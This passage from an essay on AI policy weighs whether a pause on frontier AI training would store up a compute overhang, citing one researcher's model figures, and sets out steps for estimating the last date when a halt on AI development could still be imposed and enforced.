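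The most important release for deferral is the first open model that can do AI research with little human help, because secret projects could then operate without most of the staff who might expose them. If a closed developer reaches that level first and nobody restricts open releases, the lags above suggest that anyone could download an equivalent model within about a year.

### Whether a pause stores up a jump in capability

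Opponents of a pause have argued since at least 2023 that it only postpones progress and then releases it all at once. If developers stop training large models but factories keep making chips, unused computing power accumulates, which AI researchers call an overhang. When the pause ends, developers can make several years' progress in a few months. This leaves them little time to study each model before they build the next, and alignment research depends on that time. A slow, orderly restart would help, but these opponents expect politics and rivals catching up to prevent one.

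Gan's model shows how large the jump could be. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to go from an AI system that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the leader pauses for 24 months at the start and then resumes at full speed with the compute that has built up, his equations give 6.5 months for the same progress. After a 36-month pause, they give 3.6 months.

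Pausing nevertheless makes a catastrophe much less likely in Gan's model. The probability falls from 80% in a race to 7% after a mutual pause of 24 months and 2.3% after one of 36 months, because safety research continues and makes every later AI model less dangerous. But Gan assumes that researchers learn as much from frozen models as from new ones. Gan also assumes that, apart from the safety research developers miss by hurrying, a given step in capability is equally risky whether it takes a week or a year. People who worry about an overhang reject both assumptions. The low figures also depend on the first country to finish being able to end the danger from the other. If it can't, the risk after a 24-month pause is still 79%.

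Supporters of a halt reply that it could cover chips and research as well as training. A limit on making new AI chips would leave less unused compute at the end of the halt. It would also keep Gan's response window from shrinking, since the window shrinks only because compute grows. This is the best answer to the objection, but it is expensive, because the same chips also serve customers and a limit would hit companies that have nothing to do with frontier training. Even MIRI's draft treaty would let factories keep producing AI chips under inspection. A ban on research would be even harder to check, and scientists could keep developing ideas in their heads while obeying it.

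A cheaper approach is to let chips accumulate but restrict how people use them, then raise the limit on training in small steps after the pause. If everyone complies, this avoids a jump when the pause ends. But a cheat could use the reserved chips for a breakout, so inspections would have to continue for as long as the reserve exists.

The objection is weaker against short halts. At the latest growth rate, the world's computing capacity grows by about 60% in six months. Even without a pause, developers would use the new chips as they arrived, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. A pause changes when that progress happens and how much safety research comes before it. But if a halt lasts several years and chipmaking continues, the overhang could undo much of the benefit, and anyone who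 proposes such a halt should say how they would manage the restart.

### Dating the last moment

Deferring alignment work is reversible on a given date if people could halt AI development then and sustain the halt until alignment research caught up. A planner can estimate the last such date in four steps.

1. Estimate how long the halt would have to last if the automated researchers disappointed.
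2. Estimate how long a halt would hold if it began next year, the year after, and so on. It ends when the first of its supports gives way, whether that is the response window, the inspectors' ability to find a secret cluster, or the lag of open models.
3. Find the latest starting date for which the halt would hold long enough.
4. Subtract the time people need to notice the problem, decide to stop and put the controls in place.

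A later halt will usually hold for less time, because violators will have more compute, better algorithms and better models to download.

Suppose a planner believes that a halt must be in force before anyone has an automated AI researcher, because secret projects would be too hard to detect afterwards. OpenAI's target for building one is March 2028. In an earlier example, a developer took up to six months to discover that it had crossed a threshold and respond. MIRI's draft allows another 120 days to register and consolidate the chips. The threshold must therefore be low enough that developers cross it by about May 2027, five months from now. If governments had already compiled the register, the date would move to September 2027. The most secure chip controls take at least three years, so they could not be ready under either schedule.

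The halt must also last long enough for alignment research to finish. If that research needed another two years, the halt in Gan's main case would end five months too soon, whenever it began. The planner would first have to secure something that makes the halt last longer, such as cheaper monitoring or a commitment to matched safety research. On these assumptions, the deadline that matters is for negotiating those terms, and it comes well before any threshold.

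All of these inputs are uncertain, so planning around the middle of the range would be a mistake. If the last moment when stopping is possible is equally likely to fall at any time between May 2027 and May 2028, a planner who waits until November 2027 has an even chance of being too late. To have a 90% chance of still being able to stop, the planner must act by early June 2027.

The planner should move the estimated date earlier whenever one of these is observed: a sharp fall in the number of chips needed to match the frontier, a shorter lag behind the leading country, a growing share of chips outside any register, or an open model that can run research projects by itself. In the example, if a revision leaves less than the ten months needed to notice the trigger, decide to act and register the chips, waiting for the trigger is no longer safe. The choice is then between starting the halt immediately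 and continuing with a plan that nobody can reverse.
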